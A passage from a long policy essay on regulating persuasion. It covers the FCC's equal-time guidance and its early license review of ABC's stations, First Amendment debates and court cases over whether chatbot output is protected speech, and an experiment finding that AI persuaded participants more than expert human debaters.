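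The timing fits, but radio was also changing in other ways in those years. Music listeners were moving from AM to FM, which left AM stations looking for something else to broadcast, and satellites had made it cheap to distribute a talk show nationally. A count of formats also doesn't show whether listeners heard a wider range of opinion. Three new talk stations with the same politics would give a town more political talk, but not the variety White had wanted.

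### Equal time for talk shows

Section 315, the equal-time law for candidates, remained in force after the fairness doctrine ended. It requires a station that gives airtime to one candidate to offer comparable time to the others. In 1959 Congress exempted "bona fide" newscasts, news interviews, some documentaries and live coverage of news events, and left the FCC to decide which programs qualified.

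The FCC has changed its interpretation of the news-interview exemption more than once. In 1960 it refused to treat Jack Paar's late-night show as a news interview. It limited the exemption to traditional news programs until 1984, when it exempted Phil Donahue's talk show, according to comments the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) filed with the agency. In 2006 FCC staff exempted the interviews on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show*, and many broadcasters took the decision to cover similar programs.

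On January 21 the FCC (2026) told television stations that the ruling had covered only Leno's show, and that it had seen no evidence that any late-night or daytime talk show then on the air would qualify for the exemption. To be exempt, a program must run on a regular schedule under the control of the broadcaster or an independent producer, and its producers must choose guests for newsworthiness "rather than partisan purposes". Anyone can check the schedule, but to apply the last condition an official has to decide why a producer booked a guest.

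The FCC was responding to a complaint with some substance. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, had counted 31 Democrats and no Republican elected officials on late-night shows in the last six months of 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions*. But an elected official triggers section 315 only when running for office, so the count does not measure how often stations owed anyone equal time.

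After the guidance, *The View*, ABC's daytime talk show, stopped hosting candidates in the months before the 2026 elections. Jimmy Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for senator from Texas, went on YouTube instead of ABC's late-night broadcast. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) lists both among the decisions that ABC's lawyers said the network had made under duress. ABC had an interest in claiming duress, but the guidance gave it an obvious reason to be careful.

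### Eight licenses

In September 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr had already called Kimmel's monologue about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk a "concerted effort to lie to the American people". Disney, which owns ABC, then briefly suspended the show, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. In a later court complaint, ABC (2026) quoted Carr's warning that companies could act on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead".

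In April 2026 Kimmel made a joke about President Trump and the first lady, and Trump told ABC to fire him. A day later, on April 28, the FCC ordered all eight stations that ABC owns, including those in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, to apply for license renewal within 30 days, according to Bloomberg's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026). The reviews were not due until October 2028.

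The chief of the FCC's Video Division issued the three-paragraph order, *In the Matter of The Walt Disney Company* (2026). He relied on a rule that lets the FCC demand an early application when it considers one "essential to the proper conduct" of an investigation, in this case into possible employment discrimination at Disney.

The government's lawyers gave a fuller account in the FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026). The FCC had opened the inquiry in early 2025, before the first dispute over Kimmel, and sent Disney questions that June and again in February 2026. Disney's second set of answers arrived on April 21, a week before the order, and the FCC found them deficient. Courts have long agreed that a station that intentionally discriminates in employment can lose its license. The lawyers added that Carr remained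 "open-minded" and that the stations could stay on the air throughout the review and any appeal of a refusal.

This is a plausible reason to investigate Disney, but a weaker one for calling in every license at once. The order did not identify any question that Disney had failed to answer, and FCC staff sent their eleven-page explanation of the shortcomings on May 15, more than two weeks later. The order was also meant to check that the stations were meeting their public-interest obligations "more broadly". That opened their programs to review in a case about hiring, and conservative groups then petitioned the FCC to refuse renewal, alleging bias.

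ABC complied with the FCC's early renewal order but objected to it. It said the agency had not demanded an early renewal in more than fifty years and had never demanded them together from a group of stations under common ownership with a network, according to the Washington Examiner's *ABC objects to 'unlawful' early license renewal for television stations* (2026). However, the FCC had sent an early renewal order to a company called Bridge News one day before ABC's. In Protect Democracy's *Opposition of Former Chairs, Commissioners, Chiefs of Staff, General Counsels* (2026), former FCC chairs, commissioners and senior staff also called the ABC proceeding unprecedented.

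On May 28, the day the stations' applications were due, the FCC (2026) reminded all broadcasters of their duty to serve the public interest. It restated the scarcity rationale and added that television has far fewer stations than radio. The government gives each license holder "a monopoly on a particular spectrum band", and the holder pays nothing for spectrum that would be worth billions. As evidence of that value, the FCC cited an auction of former television spectrum that raised $19.8 billion.

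Those figures also support the other side. If an auction can allocate television frequencies to phone companies, Coase was right that nobody needs to compare the bidders' programs. Coats (2026) reports in *FCC Public Interest Power Is a Constitutional Relic* that David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework behind the notice technically obsolete and constitutionally indefensible.

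The notice also undercut the government's position in court. In it, the FCC listed demanding an early renewal application, along with fines and hearings, as actions it may take when it "finds that a broadcaster has failed to serve the public interest", and cited the ABC order as an example. In September its lawyers told the judge that the same order was an ordinary investigative step that did not affect ABC's rights.

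### What the judge blocked

ABC and Disney sued in August 2026, arguing that the FCC's early license review was retaliation for their speech. On November 25, Judge Loren AliKhan, a Biden nominee on the federal district court in Washington, ruled mostly in their favor. She granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction against the review, writing that "this is not a close case", as the Associated Press reported in *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (2026). She also refused to dismiss the lawsuit.

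The main dispute was over why the FCC had ordered the review. Its lawyers argued that the real reason was Disney's poor answers, and that ABC had to prove the agency would not have ordered the review without its hostility to ABC's speech. AliKhan found that ABC had met this burden "at this stage" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). She relied heavily on public statements. NPR reports that she counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called for the FCC to take away ABC's licenses, and wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders".

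The lawyers also argued that AliKhan had no power to hear the case, because Congress sends challenges to FCC decisions to the appeals courts, and the FCC had not yet refused anyone a license. She replied that losing a license was such an extreme penalty that the review by itself could "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness".

The judge declined ABC's broader request to forbid "any actions, formal or informal", that would coerce the network into changing its editorial decisions, because ABC had not specified any future threats beyond the renewal proceedings. She also accepted that the FCC may enforce the law as it sees fit, provided it does not punish broadcasters for disfavored speech. The equal-time guidance and the public-interest standard therefore remain in place, and the ruling does not prevent Carr from criticizing ABC's programs.

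An FCC spokesperson called the part of the ruling that favored ABC wrong on the facts and the law. Two days later, Carr told CNBC that broadcasters, unlike cable companies and newspapers, must serve their whole community, and that many had ignored this duty (quoted in DailyFoxNews, *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr Plans Continued Legal Action Against ABC*, 2026). He has said the FCC will appeal (Butts, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*, 2026). An appeals court could accept the jurisdiction argument without deciding whether Carr had retaliated.

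### The case for licensing

The FCC has also used its power over licenses for purposes that few people would object to. In 2016 it ordered a hearing on whether a radio station deserved renewal after one of its contests led to a contestant's death. It requires every station to publish lists of the local issues it has covered and the programs that covered them. For years it required stations to keep a main studio in or near the community they served. Under the Children's Television Act of 1990, it considers at renewal whether a television station has served children's educational needs.

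Licensing could also help people whom a station ignored. Viewers in Jackson, Mississippi, complained in the 1960s that the television station WLBT shut out Black citizens and their views. The FCC renewed the license anyway, and in 1969 the D.C. Circuit threw out the renewal. A right of reply would not have done much for those viewers, since they objected to the station's whole output.

It is harder to know how much programming stations aired because of the routine duties. A station that lists its local news programs might have aired them anyway, because local news attracts advertisers. The duties more plausibly increased educational children's programming, which earns less. The FCC has dropped several local-service requirements, including the main-studio rule in 2017, reasoning that stations could serve their communities without them.

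Defenders of licensing can also say that the courts restrained the FCC. Anna Gomez, the agency's only Democratic commissioner, said that AliKhan's decision had exposed it as a "paper tiger" and urged other broadcasters to fight back. The injunction is a real check, but it came almost seven months after the order and about three weeks after the elections, by which time *The View* had already gone through the campaign without candidates on the show. ABC also had a wealthy parent and, in Trump's and Carr's statements, unusually good evidence of motive. A small station facing an official who kept his reasons private would have had less money to sue and much less evidence.

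### Why it was easy to abuse

The FCC's powers over broadcasters give officials wide discretion. Under the fairness doctrine, officials had to decide which views were significant, and under the equal-time guidance they have to decide whether a booking was partisan. The "public interest, convenience, or necessity" standard can cover almost anything a station does. When a standard is that loose, an official who dislikes a program can usually find a respectable reason to look into it, and the broadcaster cannot easily show that it has complied.

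This looseness is dangerous because stations depend on license renewal. Losing a license ends a station's business, which a limited fine need not do, so the owner has reason to give way long before anyone rules against the station. A division chief ordered the review of ABC without a vote of the commissioners. The 1960s campaign required even less official action, because private complainants could start the process.

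The four-part test does not address this problem, because a rule can match a harm as written and still give officials leverage over things it does not mention. Anyone proposing special rules for AI persuasion should also ask how a hostile administration could use them. If an agency judged whether a chatbot's answers were balanced and used that judgment to decide whether to renew its maker's permit, it would have much the same power over the company as the FCC has over ABC. Requiring chatbots to identify themselves as machines would leave officials far less to decide.

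Zycherman wants Congress or the Supreme Court to make rules on broadcast content face the same First Amendment tests as rules on any other medium. This would remove the legal basis for policing balance and news coverage. It might not have prevented the order against ABC, though, because the FCC's stated reason was hiring, which is not speech. As long as the agency can call in a license early, it can look for a reason unrelated to what the station broadcast.

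## Does free-expression law protect what an AI system says?

If the words a chatbot produces are not speech under the First Amendment, the government needs no special reason to regulate them. Scarcity and pervasiveness mattered in the broadcasting cases because radio stations were plainly speaking. Nobody has to prove that cars are scarce before setting a standard for brakes. Courts uphold ordinary business rules as long as a legislature could reasonably have thought they would help, and under that standard a state could restrict persuasive AI on the strength of a plausible worry. (European courts start from a human-rights convention, which frames the question differently.)

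The state could also restrict AI in ways that hardly anyone would defend. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024) imagines a law that forbids AI to make negative statements about the president but allows positive and neutral ones. For comparison, he describes draft Chinese rules from April 2023 that would have required companies to reflect "socialist core values" and barred negative statements about the nation's leaders. American lawyers call such restrictions viewpoint discrimination because they suppress one side of an argument, and courts almost never allow them. But someone's rights have to be at stake, and it is not obvious whose if no human wrote the words.

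A chatbot has no free-speech rights of its own. Sunstein points out that a toaster has no First Amendment rights, and neither does a dolphin, even though it can communicate. The only case he found on the rights of animals was a dispute over whether Blackie the Talking Cat needed a business license. In 1983 a federal appeals court rejected Blackie's free-speech claim in a footnote because a cat is not a "person".

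### Three people who might hold the right

Suppose a town is about to vote on borrowing money for a new school, and a resident asks a chatbot about it. The developer that trained the chatbot might claim the answer as its own speech, or at least as the result of choices like those a newspaper editor makes. That claim would protect the developer against rules about what its chatbot must or must not say, even if no customer complained. If the resident has the chatbot draft a letter to the local paper, then signs and sends it, she is a speaker too, and her right covers what she makes with the tool. If she only reads the answer, she is a listener, and her right as a listener would protect her access to it even if nobody counts as having spoken.

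The letter-writer's claim is the easiest to accept. When the government forbids someone to use AI-written text because it criticizes the president, the rule restricts a person, and Sunstein treats the AI as that person's instrument. A senator is speaking when she reads a speech her staff wrote, and it is hard to see why software should change that. She is also responsible for what she reads. In one of Sunstein's examples, a man asks ChatGPT to libel his neighbor and posts the result. Sunstein thinks courts should treat him like a journalist who repeats another journalist's libel, and ask whether he knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was.

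Some speech, including bribery, extortion, criminal solicitation and false commercial advertising, is unprotected no matter who or what produces it. In April 2023 Sunstein got ChatGPT to write an advertisement claiming that aspirin prevents cancer. A state could punish a drug company for running that advertisement whether a person or an AI wrote it. These exceptions cover some of the worst AI persuasion, such as scams, without any theory of AI speech, but they don't cover political argument, where the Constitution protects a great deal that is unfair and some of what is false.

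### Listening to someone who has no rights

When the resident simply asks about the school vote, perhaps nobody chose the words of the answer, so her right to read them cannot depend on a speaker's right to say them. Sunstein finds support for such a right in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). The Attorney General had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak. As a foreigner seeking entry, Mandel had no First Amendment right to come, but the Supreme Court agreed that the refusal affected the professors' right to hear him.

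The professors lost anyway. The Court held that the government has broad power over who enters the country, and that the Attorney General only had to give a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason. Sunstein regards that part of the ruling as specific to immigration. On his reading, the law against criticizing the president would be unconstitutional as long as Americans wanted to read the AI's output.

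Peter Salib, a law professor who also advises the Center for AI Safety, accepts in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that people have an interest in listening to AI, but he thinks this interest gets only the weak protection the professors got. He would let a "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest justify a rule on what AI produces. Both men think listeners have a right, but they disagree about how often listeners would win in court.

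Corbin Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, leaves *Mandel* out of his argument because he thinks it favors neither side. He prefers *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a postcard asking for it. The Court found that the law limited the addressee's rights. The case is useful for AI because the government lost, unlike in *Mandel*, even though a publisher in Beijing presumably had no more claim to First Amendment protection than Mandel did. The burden was also tiny, so a state that made adults fill in a form before a chatbot would discuss politics with them would have trouble distinguishing its form from the postcard.

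Barthold also uses *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court threw out a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book. If booksellers had to answer for the contents of every book, they would stock fewer, and the public would lose access to books that the law protects. A developer liable for every sentence its chatbot produced would presumably make the chatbot more cautious, leaving its users worse off.

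These cases strongly support the argument, but people wrote the propaganda in *Lamont* and the books in *Smith*. Barthold acknowledges that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the counterpart of someone's right to speak. The Court has never ruled on words that had no author, and Sunstein himself calls it an unanswered question whether people have a constitutional right to hear from AI. The right protects people who want to hear something, so it helps the resident who asked a question more than it helps the owner of a bot that starts conversations with strangers.

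Listeners' rights have also been used to justify regulating speakers. In *Red Lion*, Justice White relied on them to make a station give airtime to someone its owner disliked. A lawmaker could use the same reasoning to require chatbots to give both sides of every public issue for their users' benefit. The main obstacle is *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 decision about social media.

### What Moody v. NetChoice settled

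In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove, demote or label what their users posted. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, asked courts to strike down both laws entirely. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court held that the lower courts had not weighed the laws' unconstitutional applications against their constitutional ones, as such a request requires. It vacated both rulings and sent the cases back.

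The formal decision went no further, but Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority, also told the lower courts how the First Amendment applied. She wrote that choosing which posts to include and how to arrange them is itself expression, even when other people wrote the posts. Her main precedent was *Tornillo*, in which a Florida newspaper had refused to print a candidate's reply. The Texas law would have kept platforms from disfavoring posts that supported Nazi ideology or advocated terrorism, and so would have changed the views the platforms conveyed. Barthold concedes that this part of the opinion was not strictly necessary to the result. Lower courts still have good reason to follow it, since a majority joined it to instruct them.

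Texas defended its law as a correction to bias in public debate. Kagan answered that the government may not decide that private speech is unbalanced and then coerce speakers into offering more of some views and less of others. Nor may it restrict some people's speech to strengthen "the relative voice of others", a principle she took from an older case on campaign money. The practice she described is close to the fairness doctrine, which *Red Lion* still permits for broadcasters. But *Moody* makes it very hard to defend any rule requiring a private chatbot to be balanced, unless a court first finds that the chatbot's output is not expression.

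The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. A July 2025 executive order requires the AI models that federal agencies use to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and names diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma they must not promote. Barthold thinks this might be constitutional, because the government can choose the words it adopts as its own. He thinks the order would plainly be unconstitutional if it applied to every chatbot in the country.

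Two passages in *Moody* left room for doubt about AI. In a footnote, Kagan did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without any independent standard for content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion, imagined a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave a large language model to work out what is hateful. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights would then have made an expressive choice. She did not answer, but judges have quoted her question since.

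### Is a chatbot like an edited newspaper?

Barthold applies Kagan's reasoning to AI developers. Developers select the text a model learns from, set its training objectives, and decide what it should refuse to do. He thinks these choices are as expressive as an editor's. As evidence that the public agrees, he cites the reaction to Google's Gemini image generator, which produced images of Asian Vikings and Black Nazis in early 2024. People were angry at Google, which promptly changed the system.

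Blame is weak evidence, since people also blame manufacturers for faulty kettles. His example shows only that people objected to the pictures because of the opinions about race they seemed to express, and that those opinions could be traced to decisions made at Google. When a company has decided how its model should treat a subject, a law that reverses the decision interferes with something much like editing. It is less clear that the company has edited the answer about the school vote if nobody there considered school bonds.

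Salib builds his case on answers like that one. A language model learns its rules for producing words in training instead of having developers write them, and those rules are too complicated for anyone to read. Developers therefore cannot say in advance how the model will respond to a new prompt. They are also not trying to convey anything in particular, as a video game designer might be. These systems are valuable because they can say almost anything, including things their developers know nothing about or would reject. Salib notes that a model asked for its favorite number can give endlessly many answers, and its developers will not share most of those preferences.

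Salib argues that a chatbot's answer is not the user's speech either, because people ask for a poem or an explanation to get something they did not already have in mind. He compares developers to parents, whose children's remarks are not their own, and users to people in conversation, who aren't the source of what the other person says. He concludes that if no one with rights is communicating, there is no protected speech.

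He still thinks free-expression law limits how the government may regulate AI. Besides the listener's interest, he recognizes that people use AI as a tool for writing and editing. He would apply intermediate scrutiny to rules on that use, much as courts do when a town limits loudspeakers. He fears that strict scrutiny would weaken or invalidate safety laws, because a law that stops AI from helping someone make a chemical weapon has to restrict what the AI can say.

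Barthold replies that courts have never measured how much human choice went into a work. Jackson Pollock did not know where all his paint would land, and a photographer leaves most of the work to the camera. An editor might pick an article on a hunch or by tossing a coin, and nobody wants a judge to investigate. Barthold also compares a language model to a library whose owner does not know every view on its shelves, but that comparison is weaker because somebody wrote each of the books. Pollock is a better example, since he had nothing in particular to say and did not control the details. But he meant to make each painting, whereas a developer usually does not know that a given conversation took place.

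Salib's comparison with parents breaks down at a different point. A parent cannot make a child argue for lower taxes with every stranger she meets, but a developer or a business customer can make a chatbot do so with an instruction. Salib writes that, with narrow exceptions, it is nearly impossible to get a model to express one's own thoughts reliably. That is fair if he means exact sentences, but it is wrong about positions, which matter most in persuasion.

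Other critics think the current rules may well protect AI speech and should be changed for that reason. Salib reports that Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, warned in 2021 that an "unthinking application" of ordinary doctrine would protect machine speech, with profound consequences for democracy. John Ehrett and Brad Littlejohn, in a 2026 essay that Barthold sets out to rebut, trace the problem to the rise of corporate speech rights. They argue that free speech was originally a natural right of human beings and should become one again. Barthold makes the strong point that newspapers and television networks are corporations too, and that without corporate speech rights, an administration that disliked them would face far fewer obstacles to acting against them.

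### A chatbot on trial in Florida

Only a few courts have considered this question so far. The best-known case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people talk with invented characters. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that year after long involvement with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss her claims on First Amendment grounds.

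In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal district court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the claims. She accepted that the company could raise its users' right to receive speech, citing a 1976 case in which a beer vendor was allowed to raise the rights of its male customers. But the company still had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. Its lawyers had compared the chatbot to people on social media and to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech. She thought they had not explained how the chatbot was similar to either, or "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

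Garcia's lawyers argued that speech requires an intention to convey a message and that language models "have no intentions in the sense that humans do", a line quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Conway did not adopt that test, which courts use for conduct such as flag burning. She relied instead on Barrett's question about human choice, and was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage. She also held that the app was a product for liability purposes to the extent that the harm came from its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not from the ideas in the conversations.

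In a blog post on the ruling, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman calls the speech holding plainly wrong. He argues that strings of words are speech by definition and that the judge should have asked who was speaking. He adds that the defendants invited the confusion by leading with the listener's right. This let them avoid saying whether they were the publishers of the chatbot's words, since claiming to be might have hurt them in a future libel case. It also meant they were relying on the right to listen of a boy who was allegedly harmed by the chatbot's words.

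Conway declined to decide the question on a motion to dismiss, when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and she left the company free to make its case again with evidence. The company asked for permission to appeal the speech question immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page by FIRE, a free-speech group that supported the request. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed "in principle" to settle, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*'s *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. The case therefore ended without a final ruling on whether a chatbot's words are speech, and a district judge's preliminary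 doubts do not bind any other court.

### Grok and the Colorado law

Developers have also sued to block AI regulation. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, challenged a Colorado law that requires reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI systems. The suit makes six constitutional claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block, summarizes xAI's free-speech arguments that the law compels speech, discriminates by content and viewpoint, and burdens users' own speech. xAI is claiming rights for itself as well as for its users, whereas Character Technologies had emphasized its users' rights.

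The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, but its complaint rests on equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The court then paused enforcement at the parties' joint request, without ruling on the First Amendment. Under that order, HR Dive reports, xAI was to seek an injunction or revise its complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a new law. The state has since changed the law, according to the title of EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. The speech theories in this case are still only a plaintiff's arguments, and they concern a law about discrimination rather than persuasion.

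### The mirror in San Jose

The most detailed ruling on automated expression concerns recommendations. A California law bars platforms from using minors' data to personalize their feeds without a parent's consent. Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, asked for a preliminary injunction. On August 5, 2026, Edward Davila, a federal judge in San Jose, refused, finding in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* that the companies had not shown that their personalized feeds were expressive.

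The companies said that each feed carried a message, roughly that the user would find these videos interesting. Davila replied that they had not decided what was interesting. A model predicts how likely a user is to like, comment on or finish a video, and the system combines such predictions into a score. A teenager who has watched cat videos gets more of them, even if no one at the company has an opinion about cats. He called such a feed "a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He did not count setting the goal of keeping people engaged as expression either.

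He treated content moderation differently, following *Moody*. When people at YouTube write a rule against videos that promote voter suppression, they are making a moral judgment, and the California law does not restrict such rules. He also noted the state's evidence that recommendation systems may promote material that violates a company's own standards, such as content encouraging self-harm. This is his best point, because it is difficult to call a feed the company's message when it contradicts the company's stated beliefs.

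The order has serious critics. The full headline of Mike Masnick's Techdirt article, *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), adds that recommending speech isn't, and it is odd that an editor should have a right to reject a story but not to put one on the front page. Davila also took the idea that some platforms are "dumb pipes" from Justice Samuel Alito, who was not writing for the majority in *Moody*. And the Supreme Court held in a 1995 parade case, which the order quotes, that speech does not need a succinct message to be protected.

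The users claimed a right to receive what the feed would have shown them, and the judge answered that minors could still search for it. Clay Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, objects that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful content efficiently. *Lamont* gives that objection some force, since the Court struck down the law in that case even though people could still get their mail by returning a postcard.

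None of this is final. Davila wrote that more evidence might show the provisions to be unconstitutional. The companies appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and later in August he refused to block the law during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). In an earlier round in 2025, the Ninth Circuit had described a spectrum from feeds that express a platform's own message to feeds that reflect users' preferences. The court declined to place whole categories of feeds on that spectrum without facts about each one.

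The reasoning does not transfer neatly to chatbots. The judge was looking for a message in how TikTok's feed orders other people's videos, whereas a chatbot writes the sentences itself. His answer to the users also fits chatbots badly. A teenager who loses a personalized feed can still look for the videos, but if a state forbids a chatbot from answering her question about the school vote, she can't look for that answer because it was never written.

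### Who is plainly speaking?

One test from the San Jose case is useful for persuasion. California argued that the companies had only decided to show users "blank", whatever the blank turned out to be, and that editorial judgment lies in filling it in. A persuader has usually filled it in already. Suppose the campaign for the new school puts a chatbot on its website and instructs it to argue for a yes vote. The campaign chose the position and the audience but not the sentences, as it does when it sends out volunteers with talking points and lets them improvise.

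Salib's main argument, that developers are not trying to say anything in particular, does not apply here, because the campaign has a specific message. Personalizing the pitch would make little difference. The San Jose companies cited a 2011 Supreme Court decision in favor of drug companies that used data on doctors' prescriptions to tailor their sales visits. Davila accepted that data about an audience may make "an otherwise expressive message more compelling", but objected that the feeds had no message to begin with.

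A resident who signs and sends an AI-drafted letter is clearly a speaker. So is a shop whose chatbot recommends the shop's mattresses, although the law gives advertising less protection than political speech and gives false advertising none. A developer that tells its general-purpose chatbot to take a side on an issue, or to stay out of it, is speaking at least through that policy.

There is no such person when a general-purpose chatbot leans toward a yes vote because of an unnoticed pattern in its training data. The same is true if a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot learns to flatter their existing opinions. The company chose the goal, as TikTok did, but it has no view on the school. Agents that act for long periods without instructions are even further from any human speaker. Sunstein remarks that the government probably would not violate Dr. Frankenstein's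 rights by silencing his monster. In these cases the listener's right may be the only protection left, and its strength depends on whether courts follow *Lamont* or *Mandel*.

Many people who want stricter rules will be frustrated that a campaign using thousands of persuasive chatbots has a strong claim to full First Amendment protection. The government will need a good reason to treat that campaign differently from one that sends out volunteers. Lawmakers have more room to regulate AI systems that persuade people in ways nobody intended.

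## Is AI more persuasive than people, and for what reason?

The most obvious reason for lawmakers to treat a campaign's chatbots differently from its volunteers would be that the chatbots are more persuasive. Until recently there was little evidence of this. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research group Forethought, cites a 2025 analysis that pooled seven studies and found no significant difference between language models and people. It was also unclear how AI would compare with skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which AI competed with debating champions and professional fundraisers.

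### How the contest worked

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a statement about UK policy from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), chatted by text with a persuader, and then rated the statement again. Software randomly assigned each participant a human or AI persuader, and nobody told them which they had. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes.

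Some participants instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. People often give slightly different answers when they rate the same statement twice, and this control group shows how much ratings change without persuasion. The effects below are the number of points a persuader moved people, compared with the control group.

The researchers instructed six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to persuade by giving information, and compared them with four groups of people. The first was ordinary Prolific workers. The second was roughly the best tenth of 1,154 other workers, selected through a four-round tournament. The third was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy statements that everyone argued about, and spent about eight paid hours researching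 them. The fourth was 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. The best performers in the last three groups could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
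| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI shifted people's views by about 12.9 points, roughly 50% more than the debaters did. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, who had only a few hours of practice. Canvassers usually work in person, so typing arguments about government policy may not have suited them.

An average could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, 4 points below AI's average in those experiments. This method pulls unusual scores toward the group's average, so it could understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were above AI's by a margin that would pass an ordinary significance test. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly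 as persuasive as the AI.

AI was especially persuasive with participants who began by opposing the statement. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group. AI's lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

### Slowing the AI down

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap from both sides. First they coached the debaters. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them. It also showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point in it. Afterward the debaters wrote longer messages and made about half as many claims again per conversation, but their results improved by only one point, which could easily be chance. Measured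 against the AI in the same experiment, their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table compares them with AI's average over three experiments.)

The researchers then made the AI wait about as long as a debater and write messages of about the same length. A debater's message had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds to write, while the AI had produced 294 words in less than a second. Language models are bad at keeping to a word count, so the researchers had to correct the target every day. The next target was (*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*), where *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far and *p* is the share of conversations already finished. With a goal of 51 words, a model that had averaged 60 by the halfway point would get a target of 42 for the rest.

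The slowed AI and the coached debaters were about equally persuasive, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of about 1.7 either way. The handicap had reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points. People stayed for as many exchanges as they did with the unrestricted AI, so the drop was not caused by people getting bored and leaving.

This is the best evidence that throughput matters, because the researchers changed it deliberately and assigned participants at random. But speed and length changed together, so their effects can't be separated. A rule that limited only the length of a chatbot's messages might have a smaller effect than limiting both, or the same one. Even the slowed AI tied with some of the best debaters in the world, who had prepared for many hours on these particular topics, and a campaign could run thousands of copies of that AI.

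### More claims, accurate or not

The researchers think that higher throughput makes the AI more persuasive by letting it make more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. Across thirteen groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people's views shifted. Once the researchers controlled for the number of claims, the AI had no significant advantage over people. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered its ratings most for argument strength and for how much people felt they had learned. Its ratings for enjoyment and for making people feel understood fell about half as much.

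The evidence about the number of claims is weaker than the evidence about throughput, because nobody assigned that number at random. The researchers also can't say why more claims would persuade. Each one might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a given person cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without examining much of it.

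Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. There was almost no connection between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up.

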